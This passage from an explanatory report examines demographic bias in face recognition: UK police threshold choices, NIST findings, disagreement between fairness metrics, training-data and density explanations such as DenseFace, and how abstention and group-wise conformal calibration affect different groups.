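The laboratory then estimated who would appear in the results if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people British police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates, although by the laboratory's figures they are about 1% of the people arrested in these six groups. White men would be 29% of the candidates and are 69% of those arrested. The laboratory points out that the mix of people searched for can affect the results more than the algorithm's bias does. Even so, the bias greatly increases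 the number of Black women among the wrongly returned candidates.

### The dispute over the threshold

At a threshold of 0.9, the test found no false positives in any group, so raising the threshold is an obvious remedy. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

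It isn't clear how many useful leads the police lost. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct identifications only from 99.0% to 91.9%. Matches in police searches fell much more, which may be because images from security cameras and phones get lower scores even when the match is right, or because many of the lost matches were wrong. Finding out would require checking a sample of the lost matches.

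The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold was in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) suggests it was about 0.8 or lower. It states that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's tests, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences in false positives are large. The real database is also about a hundred times bigger than the test one, which probably means more false positives at the same threshold.

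In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement algorithm, with operational testing to begin early in 2026. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that it had "no statistically significant bias". In its written summary, the Home Office claims only that the algorithm *can be used* at settings with no significant demographic variation. For false positives, that was also true of the old software at the 0.9 setting, so it matters how many correct matches the new algorithm still finds at such a setting. The new algorithm appears to be made by Idemia, since the Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) lists a separate report on an Idemia algorithm for a new national matching service.

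### Disagreement among fairness metrics

The UK results also show that two reasonable measures of bias, the ratio of false positive rates and the difference between them, can give different answers about which threshold is fairer. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black subjects was about 140 times the rate for white subjects, and the difference was 5.5 percentage points. At 0.7, the rates were 51.0% and 11.6%, so the ratio fell to 4.4 but the difference grew to 39.4 points. The lower threshold raised the false positive rate for both groups and exposed many more Black people to a false match, but an operator who reported only the ratio could use it to make the system look fairer.

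NIST's tables include several summary measures. One divides the worst group's error rate by the best group's. Another divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, and a third is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. Suppose that two algorithms have these false match rates per million comparisons:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
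|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Algorithm B | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2.1 |

Algorithm A is fairer by the first measure, and B is fairer by the second. Yet no group is better off with B, and three of B's groups have a higher rate than any group has with A. NIST reduces this problem by setting thresholds so that every algorithm has the same overall false match rate, but a buyer comparing figures from different tests may not have that protection.

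*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research in which the testing company Fime and academic partners concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias. Each group's error rates, listed separately at the threshold the operator will use, are harder to misread than any summary.

### Evidence that training data matter

The strongest evidence that training data plays a part comes from NIST's 2019 results. Most algorithms had high false positive rates for East Asian faces, but a number of those developed in China had low ones, sometimes lower than for white faces. According to a later NIST presentation, some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates in Europe. It would be difficult to explain why the pattern reverses with the developer's location if East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart.

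Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2011) reported an earlier case of this reversal in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*. They compared a combination of Western algorithms with a combination of East Asian ones and found that, at strict thresholds, each did better on faces from its own region. Those algorithms predated modern deep networks, so the effect doesn't depend on one kind of model.

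This is still indirect evidence. Grother and colleagues used the developer's location as a stand-in for training data they had not seen, and they said they did not analyse causes. Chinese developers may also have tuned their systems on East Asian faces or chosen designs that worked well on them. But these explanations also involve data from the developer's own region, so they don't much weaken the case that data plays a part.

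Improvements in accuracy after the Gender Shades audit also suggest that training data matter. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies' classifiers and found that error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Microsoft said it had expanded its training data with attention to skin tone, gender and age. It had also improved the classifier itself, so the audit can't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

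The cause of Cognitec's improvement is just as hard to identify. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the version the police use dates from 2020. Between the company's 2018 and 2024 submissions to NIST, the false match rate for its worst group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% to 0.5%. The company had replaced its face-finding component in some later versions, and the figures don't show whether the drop came from such changes or from better training data.

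NIST has become more willing to say what causes differences in false positives. Its recent document attributes them to algorithms that were neither trained on diverse data nor trained to equalise false positive rates. The training objective matters as well as the data, because a developer who rewards a network only for overall accuracy has no reason to expect equal error rates, even with excellent data.

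### Balanced data and unequal results

Training on equal numbers of faces from each group does not necessarily remove the gaps, which suggests that under-representation is not the whole explanation. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Matthew Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained only on African faces was less biased than one trained on a racially balanced set. Sets with extra African faces also gave more equal results than balanced ones.

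Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang and Kevin Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, also found that training on equal numbers of men and women did not make face recognition equally accurate for both. They trained 42 networks with different proportions of men and women, and the balanced data did not produce the smallest accuracy gap.

Training data do matter, because the bias changed when Gwilliam and colleagues changed only the mix of faces. But these experiments refute the idea that equal numbers from each group are the right target. One group may need more examples than another because its photographs vary more or because its members are harder for the network to tell apart.

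The gap between women and men is especially hard to explain by under-representation. It appeared with most of the algorithms and datasets in NIST's tests, whereas the gap for East Asian faces depended on the developer. Women may be somewhat under-represented in many face datasets, but probably not enough to explain an error rate two to five times as high as men's.

### Photographs, hair, design and thresholds

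The best evidence for image quality as a cause comes from NIST's false negative results. The same algorithms, with the same training data, had their lowest false negative rate for Black people in mugshots and higher rates for African-born people in border photographs. Police took the mugshots with equipment standardised to give good images of people of all races, while border officers have to work fast in poor conditions. The two sets show different people, and the time between photographs may also have differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image quality. But the mechanism is plausible, as NIST explains that poor lighting underexposes dark skin and that a camera set for average height photographs very tall or short people at an angle.

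Image quality explains false positives less well, because the large differences appear even in good portraits. NIST makes this point in response to critics who call its test photographs unrealistically clean. Poor images can still cause false positives. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed that two different people could get a high similarity score when one image was only 32 by 24 pixels, and that false matches rose when faces turned away from the camera.

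The best evidence that hairstyle contributes to the gender gap in accuracy comes from an experiment in *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are* (Albiero and Bowyer, 2020). Women's hair covers part of the face more often than men's, which leaves the algorithm less to compare. When the researchers equalised the amount of visible face, the false non-match rate, which had been higher for women, became higher for men. Hairstyle did not explain women's higher false match rate, which the researchers suggested occurs because women's faces resemble each other more.

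In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Vidya Muthukumar and colleagues (2018) tested whether hair or skin tone explained the Gender Shades errors on darker-skinned women. They cropped the hair out of photographs and, separately, altered the skin tone, but neither feature seemed to account for the errors. Their analysis pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and they found that classifiers treated make-up as a strong sign of a female face. A classifier could learn to associate make-up with women even if its training data contained many darker-skinned women.

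The design of the model also affects bias. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Samuel Dooley and colleagues (2023) kept the training data the same while searching automatically through network designs and training settings. They found networks that were both more accurate and fairer than the standard designs. NIST's 2019 test offers further support, since some algorithms that search a database of faces showed no detectable gaps between demographic groups. Grother and colleagues note that such a system can use the database to reduce differences, which a system comparing two photographs can't do. Some developers, for instance, adjust each similarity score according to the other scores in the same search.

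Thresholds determine how many of the differences in similarity scores become errors, but they don't create those differences. With the same training data, the UK software had a false positive rate for Black women of 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8 and zero at 0.9.

Training data are therefore a good explanation for much of the regional gap in false positives, a partial one for gender classification and a weak one for false negatives in badly lit photographs. The published results don't show the cause for the UK software.

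### What a coverage score could have caught

Outsiders can't compute coverage scores for these systems without the developers' training data, so any judgement has to rest on how the systems failed.

The tiny image in Grother's talk is the most promising case for a coverage score. A face 32 pixels wide is unlike an ordinary training photograph, and he advises keeping such anomalous inputs away from the network. A coverage score could help with this, provided the network doesn't represent the blurred face the same way as a clear one. A badly underexposed border photograph might also get a low score. A simple check of resolution and brightness would catch many of the same images and show the officer what to fix.

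A coverage score might have alerted Microsoft, IBM and Face++ to the bias that Gender Shades found in their classifiers. Lorsung's age estimator was far more uncertain about women when its training data contained none, and darker-skinned women may have been nearly as rare in the companies' data. But if a classifier relied on make-up, it could have represented a woman without make-up much like the many men in its training data, and her high coverage score would have given no warning. The companies would also have needed portraits of darker-skinned women to run through the model, and if those portraits were correctly labelled, they could have counted the errors without a score.

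Of the gaps in NIST's tests, the regional one is most plausibly explained by under-representation in training data. If a developer's training data had few East Asian faces, a coverage score might have flagged new ones as atypical. The developer could not have used the score to predict the type of error, because a rare kind of face could produce false matches, false non-matches or both. The score might also have missed the problem, since faces that a system confuses can lie close together in a dense region of feature space.

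For the UK software, a score that responded mainly to skin tone would have flagged both Black men and Black women. That would have been misleading about false positives, which were rare for the men and common for the women. A useful score would have had to identify Black women specifically, as a test with 60 of them did directly.

Some causes of bias lie outside the training data. The Federation of American Scientists attributes part of the harm from face recognition at Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, to the company's decision to use it mainly in disproportionately non-white communities. An operator can change who gets wrongly matched by choosing where to put the cameras, adding people to the database or lowering the match threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, but these decisions don't change any face's coverage score.

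## Why faces that are often confused can look typical

The people a face recognition system most often confuses tend to have many others close to them in representation space. A coverage score flags faces with few close neighbours, so it will treat these faces as well covered.

### How training spreads people apart

Most modern face recognition networks are trained as classifiers with one class per person. In ArcFace, a common method, the network scales every representation to length 1, so each photograph is a point on a sphere. The similarity of two photographs is the cosine of the angle between them. Each person in the training data also has a centre on the sphere, and training pulls a person's photographs towards their own centre and away from everyone else's. If a photograph is at an angle $\theta_y$ from its own centre and $\theta_c$ from the centre of person $c$, training minimises

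$$-\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{c\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_c}}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor. The margin $m$, often about 29°, makes the photograph count as farther from its own centre than it is, so the network has to separate people by more than it otherwise would.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, point out that the centres are not used after training. Training never pushed apart the new people a deployed system encounters, so the system can separate them only if the network learned features that distinguish people like them. Training on few members of a group does little to teach the network how they differ, so new members may end up crowded together. *Class Balanced Training for Deep Face Recognition* (2020) gives a similar explanation, in which classes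 with many training images take up more of the space and leave less room for people who resemble the rarer classes.

### Two groups and one threshold

To illustrate the problem, suppose photographs are points on a circle. The passport photographs of four people from group A lie at 0°, 40°, 80° and 120°, and those of four people from group B lie at 200°, 210°, 220° and 230°. A new photograph of any of these people lies up to 15° from their passport photograph in group A, but only up to 4° from it in group B.

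The system reports a match whenever two photographs are less than 18° apart. It makes no mistakes on group A. In group B, it confuses three of the six pairs of passport photographs, because neighbours are only 10° apart. A coverage rule that flags anyone whose nearest neighbour is more than 30° away would flag all of group A and nobody in group B.

A threshold of 5° would separate everyone in group B correctly but fail to recognise many people in group A. The system would make no errors with a threshold of 18° for group A and 5° for group B, so a test that gives each group its own threshold would not reveal any problem.

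### Accurate on Asian faces, but with many false matches

*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real models. It uses Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set of about 40,000 photographs labelled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. The standard RFW test chooses the best threshold for each group separately. On that test, a CosFace model trained on the large Glint360K dataset was 99.5% accurate on Asian faces and 98.1% to 98.5% accurate on the other three groups.

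They then used one threshold for everyone, set so that Caucasian faces gave 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people. The same model gave 7.69 false matches per 1,000 for Asian faces, 8.82 for African faces and 5.96 for Indian faces.

These results are compatible because accuracy at a group's own threshold depends on the gap between its same-person and different-person scores. If a model gives all pairs of Asian faces higher scores, as the UK police software may do, the best threshold for Asian faces also rises, and accuracy need not fall. At a threshold shared by all groups, more pairs of different Asian people score high enough to be falsely matched.

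The two tests also used different pairs. The standard test has a few thousand pairs of different people per group, chosen to be hard to tell apart, whereas the shared-threshold test used all of the roughly 50 million possible pairs per group. The choice of pairs affects the results for some models. The strongest model Bultygov and colleagues tested was also most accurate on Asian faces in the standard test. When it was tested on all possible pairs, still with separate thresholds, it recognised a smaller share of same-person pairs for Asian faces than for any other group (99.4%, against 99.8% for Caucasian faces).

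Bultygov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on RB-WebFace, using the same pairs for both measurements. Sevastopolsky, Malkov and colleagues (2022) introduced this larger test set in *How to Boost Face Recognition with StyleGAN?* The table shows results for an AdaFace model trained on the MS1MV2 dataset, with each group's threshold set to allow 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons.

| Group | Same-person pairs recognised, own threshold | False matches per 1,000, shared threshold |
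|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 97.5% | 1.00 |
| African | 94.6% | 2.69 |
| Asian | 98.4% | 5.16 |
| Indian | 98.4% | 4.50 |

The model recognised Asian and Indian people better than other groups when each group had its own threshold, but those two groups had the most false matches when all groups shared one threshold.

Separate thresholds are hard to use in practice because the operator would have to know or guess each person's group, and the two photographs in a comparison may show people from different groups. Linghu and colleagues note that the international standard for measuring demographic differences, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends a single threshold for all groups.

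### Adjusting scores for crowding

DenseFace, the method that Bultygov and colleagues propose, lowers the scores of faces in crowded regions. It leaves the trained network alone and works as follows:

1. **Reference set.** The researchers chose 54,000 people from Glint360K, with equal numbers from each of the eight combinations of race and gender, and averaged each person's representations.
2. **Neighbours.** For a new photograph, the method finds the 128 people in this set with the most similar representations.
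3. **Density.** It averages these 128 representations. If they all point in nearly the same direction, the length $r$ of the average is close to 1. With $d = 512$ numbers per representation, the local density is

$$\kappa = \frac{r\,(d-r^2)}{1-r^2}$$

4. **Score.** It combines the representations $z_i$ and $z_j$ of two photographs with their densities:

$$S_{ij} = \log C(\kappa_i) + \log C(\kappa_j) - \log C(\|\kappa_i z_i + \kappa_j z_j\|)$$

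Here $C$ is the normalising constant of the von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere. In effect, two faces in a crowded region must be more similar than two in a sparse region to get the same score.

The representations of different people are almost at right angles to each other, and Bultygov and colleagues found that this made the densities nearly the same for every face. They therefore subtract 60° from each angle between neighbours before computing $r$, and treat angles below 60° as zero.

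After this step, non-Caucasian faces generally had higher densities than Caucasian faces, and women's faces had higher densities than men's. The table shows false matches per 1,000 comparisons on RFW before and after DenseFace. The shared threshold always gives 1 per 1,000 for Caucasian faces.

| Model and training set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, Glint360K | 8.82 → 0.91 | 7.69 → 0.43 | 5.96 → 0.62 |
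| AdaFace, WebFace4M | 7.67 → 1.10 | 5.84 → 0.63 | 5.62 → 0.73 |
| AdaFace (larger), WebFace4M | 7.98 → 1.22 | 5.55 → 0.81 | 5.93 → 0.89 |
| AdaFace (larger), WebFace12M | 6.66 → 1.71 | 4.77 → 1.19 | 5.44 → 1.36 |

With a separate threshold for each of the four groups, the last model recognised an average of 99.59% of same-person pairs both before and after the adjustment. When the researchers pooled the groups and allowed one false match per million comparisons, the adjustment raised the share from 94.7% to 95.3%. Searching the reference set made processing take almost six times as long. A small network trained to predict the density directly added less than 2% to the processing time and was slightly better at equalising this model's false match rates.

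*Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) describes an older method that also avoids group labels. The method groups similar representations into clusters and adjusts each score by the difference between the local and global thresholds. When Linghu and colleagues tried it on RFW, inequality in false matches did not change.

### Testing the DenseFace result

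The size of the correction depends heavily on the number of neighbours. These are the false matches per 1,000 for the CosFace model:

| Neighbours | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 1.88 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| 1,024 | 4.89 | 3.26 | 2.95 |

A developer could make the false match rate for Asian faces anything from a hundredth of the Caucasian rate to three times that rate by changing the number of neighbours. No single value suits every group. With 128 neighbours, the rate is about right for African faces but over-corrected for Asian faces, which have fewer than half as many false matches as Caucasian faces. With 256, it is right for Asian faces but too high for African faces.

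Bultygov and colleagues also compared these values on RFW, the test they used for their main results. On RB-WebFace, using 128 neighbours reduced the AdaFace model's false-match rate for Asian faces from 5.16 to 2.38 per 1,000, which still leaves a large gap. Density evidently contains information about which groups have too many false matches, but it doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

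The racial pattern appears only in how densely other people's faces surround a given face. When Bultygov and colleagues measured how tightly each person's own photographs cluster, they found almost the same distribution for every racial group. That tightness mostly reflects how alike the photographs are. Consecutive frames of a video, for example, will form a very tight cluster whoever they show.

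The balanced reference set is essential. With a simpler density score and one of the AdaFace models, an unbalanced set left the rate for Indian faces at 5.40 per 1,000, hardly below the unadjusted 5.62. Balancing the set reduced it to 0.56. This is probably because an unbalanced set contains few people similar to a given Indian face, so the face's 128 nearest neighbours include less similar people and the score does not reflect the crowding.

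A coverage score computed against the real training data has the same problem. A group's region looks sparser if the group has few members and denser if those members are poorly separated. These effects can cancel out, so a group with far too many false matches could get a low, high or ordinary coverage score.

DenseFace needs no demographic labels for the people it is used on, but the researchers had to label Glint360K with race and gender classifiers to balance the reference set. If those classifiers make more mistakes on some groups, the reference set will be unbalanced.

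The share of women in RFW also differs between groups, which skews the comparison. In *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022) estimate that women make up 1.6% of the African photographs, compared with 26% to 32% for the other groups. About 97% of random African pairs therefore show two people of the same sex, but only 60% of Caucasian pairs do. Since systems rarely confuse a man with a woman, this difference alone might make the African false match rate about 1.6 times the Caucasian rate, which is far too little to explain a factor of 8.82.

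An operator could reverse the coverage rule and flag faces in dense regions. Bultygov and colleagues tried removing the photographs with the highest densities while keeping the threshold fixed. This reduced false matches for African and Indian faces but helped less with Asian and Caucasian faces. High density is therefore a weaker warning of false matches for Asian faces, even though they had many.

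### Does under-representation cause the crowding?

We can't use the composition of the training sets to settle this for the models in the DenseFace table. Bultygov and colleagues call those sets racially uneven but don't report each group's share, and Linghu and colleagues note that WebFace-260M, the source of the WebFace sets, lacks reliable demographic labels.

*Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that East Asia and India together contributed just 8% of commonly used training data. Kolla and Savadamuthu give figures for MS1MV3, a close relative of the MS1MV2 set used for the RB-WebFace results above: 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian. If MS1MV2 has similar shares, under-representation could explain why Caucasian faces had the fewest false matches and African faces the second-fewest. It would not explain why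 Asian faces had more false matches than Indian faces, because Asian faces would be more common in the training data.

Kolla and Savadamuthu provide more direct evidence by changing the training data. They trained 16 models with the same network design, 15 of them on different combinations of the four groups. For each model and group, they found the distance threshold that would produce 1 false match per 1,000 comparisons. A larger threshold means the model separates different people better. When they trained on one group alone, the threshold was largest for that group, so training on a group spread its members apart. The model trained on MS1MV3 had the largest threshold for Caucasian faces, while a model trained on all four groups equally had similar thresholds for all of them.

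These thresholds are imprecise because the test had at most 6,000 pairs of different people per group, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 is at most six pairs. Small differences in threshold can also mean large differences in false matches. Bultygov and colleagues trained a CosFace model on the same balanced data, with 7,000 people from each group, and tested it on all possible pairs. At the shared threshold, it gave 1.66 false matches per 1,000 for Asian faces, 4.01 for Indian faces and 6.15 for African faces. Most of the gap the Glint360K model had shown for Asian faces was gone, but the gap for African faces was still large. The two datasets also differ in size, so balance may not be the only reason for the change.

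Linghu and colleagues compared balanced training with training on a larger dataset whose racial mix roughly matches the world's population. They measured inequality in false matches with a version of the Gini coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. On RFW, the two models had almost identical scores, 0.6372 and 0.6369. This is weak evidence that balancing made no difference, because the reported RFW scores move in steps of about 0.06, as they would if each depended on only about 11 false matches. On another test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild, inequality was 0.44 after balanced training and 0.82 after unbalanced training.

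They also tried to reduce crowding directly. Their training method compares each face with the ten most similar faces of other people in the same demographic group and pushes them apart. With the larger of two networks, this lowered inequality on Balanced Faces in the Wild from 0.64 to 0.34. The training data were already balanced, so balancing alone had left some crowding that a different training objective could remove.

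*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that balanced training did not remove the crowding of women's faces either. It also reviews attempts to explain the crowding by face shape, in which matching men and women on facial proportions, or on how much face height varied, made no clear difference.

The same review casts doubt on skin tone as an explanation. Using photographs of African American men, researchers compared pairs of ordinary similarity with the pairs that a system was most likely to confuse. If dark skin itself caused false matches, the easily confused pairs should have contained more of the darkest-skinned men, but the mix of skin tones was almost the same in both groups.

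Under-representation therefore contributes to crowding, and for Asian faces it may be the main cause. But a developer who finds a crowded group can't conclude that the training data contain too few of its members, because crowding can persist even when groups are equally represented.

### Searching for crowded groups

*Latent Feature Alignment* (Serna, 2025) proposes a way to find such groups without labels for race, gender or any other attribute, though it needs to know which photographs show the same person. The method starts from small sets of similar photographs. For each set, it averages the photographs' representations, giving each person equal weight, to get a direction. It then adds the photograph whose representation is closest to that direction, recalculates the average and repeats until none of the remaining photographs is close enough. Finally, it looks for crowded groups, where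 photographs of different people are unusually similar, rather than sparse ones.

Serna examined four of the groups that the method found in RFW. The table shows ArcFace's false match rates within each group and for people who fit roughly the same description, according to attribute labels from five vision-language models. The threshold was loose, at a cosine similarity of 0.2.

| Group | Found by the method | Selected by labels |
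|---|---|---|
| Blonde white women | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Young Indian women | 18.0% | 5.2% |
| Indian men with turbans | 21.5% | 15.2% |
| Chinese men with moustaches, in black-and-white photographs | 31.8% | 14.5% |

The rate was 0.57% for a random selection of photographs, so the rates for the four groups were 9 to 56 times as high. Three other recognition models showed the same broad pattern.

Those ratios exaggerate the bias. A random selection contains many pairs of people who differ in sex and race, which are easy to tell apart. The method also builds each group from faces that resemble one another. Serna used a cut-off of about 0.40 to form ArcFace groups of 100 photographs in another dataset. At that cut-off, the average similarity within a group must be at least about 0.15, which is close to the matching threshold of 0.2, so any group collected this way would have a high false match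 rate.

The differences between the four groups are more informative, because the method found all four groups in the same way. The rate for the Chinese men was six times that for the blonde white women, and the confidence intervals are far apart. The rates also differ widely between the labelled groups, whose members were not chosen for having similar representations.

The groups are fairly easy to interpret. In RFW, two photographs in the same group differed on average in 1.9 of ten attributes, such as age, hair colour and headwear, compared with 2.9 for k-means, a standard clustering method. But a group can still combine a demographic trait with a property of the photograph. The Chinese men might be hard to tell apart because of their faces, their moustaches or the lack of colour, and Serna acknowledges that observational data can't separate these causes. A developer could test the effect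 of colour by converting other photographs to black and white and measuring how many more false matches result.

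## Who is affected when flagged cases are refused or sent to a person

A flag affects people only when a system acts on it, usually by withholding the model's output or passing the case to a person, which researchers call abstention. Whether abstention helps someone depends on what the output would have done to them. When a passport gate flags a traveller, they have to queue for an officer, even if the gate would have recognised them correctly. But if police software would have wrongly matched someone with a suspect, they are better off when the system withholds the match.

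### Errors avoided and correct outputs delayed

Suppose 10,000 people use a system, 1,000 from a minority and 9,000 from the majority. The system flags 300 people in the minority and 200 in the majority. The overall flag rate is 5%, which many operators would accept, but the rate is 30% for the minority and 2.2% for the majority.

Flag rates alone don't show whether the system flags the right cases. Let $c(x)$ be any score that is higher for more trustworthy outputs, and let $\tau$ be the threshold below which the system abstains. Then

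$$\text{answer rate} = P(c(x) \geq \tau), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = P(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid c(x) \geq \tau)$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer and $y$ the right one. Papers usually call the answer rate "coverage", which has nothing to do with how well the training data cover an input. A stricter threshold lowers the answer rate and usually raises selective accuracy. British police forces objected to this trade-off when a higher match threshold cost them leads.

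The table adds some invented error counts to the example.

| | Minority | Majority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 150 | 180 | 330 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 180 | 140 | 320 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 85.0% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
| Selective accuracy | 95.7% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

With these numbers, flagging stops 120 of the model's 150 errors on the minority and shrinks the accuracy gap from 13 points to about 3. But 18% of the minority face a delay or refusal even though the model was right about them, compared with 1.6% of the majority. If the dataset covered the minority poorly, its members are worse off either way, through errors or through extra checks.

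The result is worse if the score is bad at ranking the minority's outputs. If only 30 of the minority's 300 flagged outputs are wrong, the other 700 outputs contain 120 errors, and the group's selective accuracy is 82.9%, lower than with no abstention. Overall accuracy still rises to 97.5%, so an operator who looked only at that figure would think the flags were working.

### When abstention widens the gap

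In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets with misleading correlations and made them abstain when softmax confidence was low. They treated each combination of label and correlated feature as a group. The last column describes the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

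| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Worst group's accuracy with more abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in portraits | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose slowly |

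Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Even on MultiNLI, where abstention raised accuracy for every group, the worst-performing group gained the least. When the classifier abstained on half the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in that group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. The system abstains when the margin is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so selective accuracy is

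$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(\text{margin} \geq \tau)}{P(\text{margin} \geq \tau) + P(\text{margin} \leq -\tau)}$$

Suppose the margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Selective accuracy at τ = 1 | Answer rate at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 82.2% | 38% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 17.8% | 38% |

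In the last group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the unconfident ones lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions including the bell curve, abstention steadily raises accuracy in groups that start above 50% and steadily lowers it in groups that start below 50%, as the worst group in CelebA did.

They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that withheld the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, regardless of group. The real classifiers did worse on the worst-performing group, so abstaining favoured the groups they already classified well.

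A low flag rate can harm a group when the model is confidently wrong about its members. In the X-ray dataset, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube to drain it, and a model can learn to rely on the tube. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube. More of these patients' cases should be flagged, because they are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

Jones and colleagues did not test coverage scores, which might catch some confident errors but can miss those that come from misleading correlations.

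### Calibrating each group separately

Conformal prediction sets are guaranteed to include the correct answer at or above a chosen rate, on average across all cases. Calibrating them separately for each group extends that guarantee to every group, but can increase the number of cases that need review.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares age groups in a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. Its models predicted whether a person had ever had a heart attack by producing a set of possible answers, and they deferred the case to a clinician if the set contained both "yes" and "no". The sets were meant to contain the true answer for 90% of people, but they did so for 99% of those aged 18 to 39 and only 82% of those aged 60 and over. The models deferred 58.6% of cases in the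 older group and 3.5% in the younger group. When they gave a single answer for someone in the older group, it was wrong 44% of the time.

Calibrating each group separately brought every group to 90% coverage, but it deferred 71.2% of the oldest group. About 35% of the single answers given to the other 28.8% are still wrong. A set with both labels always contains the correct label, so the 10% of the group whose sets miss it must all be people who got a single answer. An operator who promises "90% coverage" should also report the error rate for single answers.

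These flags probably have little to do with missing data. A model can easily rule out a past heart attack for most young adults, but older people with similar survey answers differ in whether they have had one. More examples of older people would not remove that ambiguity.

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) describes skin-disease classifiers trained on representations from a Google skin-image model. It used one dataset of mostly white patients and one of Asian patients, with an 80% coverage target for the conformal sets, which list the possible diagnoses for each case. For each disease, the right diagnosis was among the two most probable labels in about 80% to 100% of cases in the first dataset and 70% to 90% in the second. Most conformal sets contained one or two labels in the first dataset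 and several in the second.

The two datasets also differ in ways other than ethnicity. The Asian dataset has 12 diagnoses and the mostly white one has eight, and the images come from different hospitals. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained one classifier on both datasets using the six diagnoses the datasets share, accuracy was 72.5% on the mostly white dataset and 65.4% on the Asian one. That comparison removes the difference in the number of diagnoses but not the difference between the images.

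Small groups can also produce gaps that aren't real. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, studied Brazilian skin photographs with about 20 light-skinned cases for every dark-skinned one. By several common measures, the model's confidence seemed less trustworthy for dark skin. The gap disappeared when they reduced the light-skinned sample to the same size. Some of these measures add up the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences in a small sample don't cancel out. The model may still have been worse calibrated for dark skin, but the sample was too small to show it.

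Flag rates don't have this built-in bias, but they are imprecise for small groups. If a system flags 6 of 20 people in a group, the group's true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

Results for broad groups can hide problems in narrower ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tilted Mondrian* that calibrating separately for women and men can leave large gaps within occupations. One group may even get larger prediction sets than the other within each occupation but smaller sets overall, because more of its members are in occupations that are easy to predict. The gap between Black women and Black men in the UK police tests is another example of a problem that broad groups can hide.

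### What a human reviewer adds

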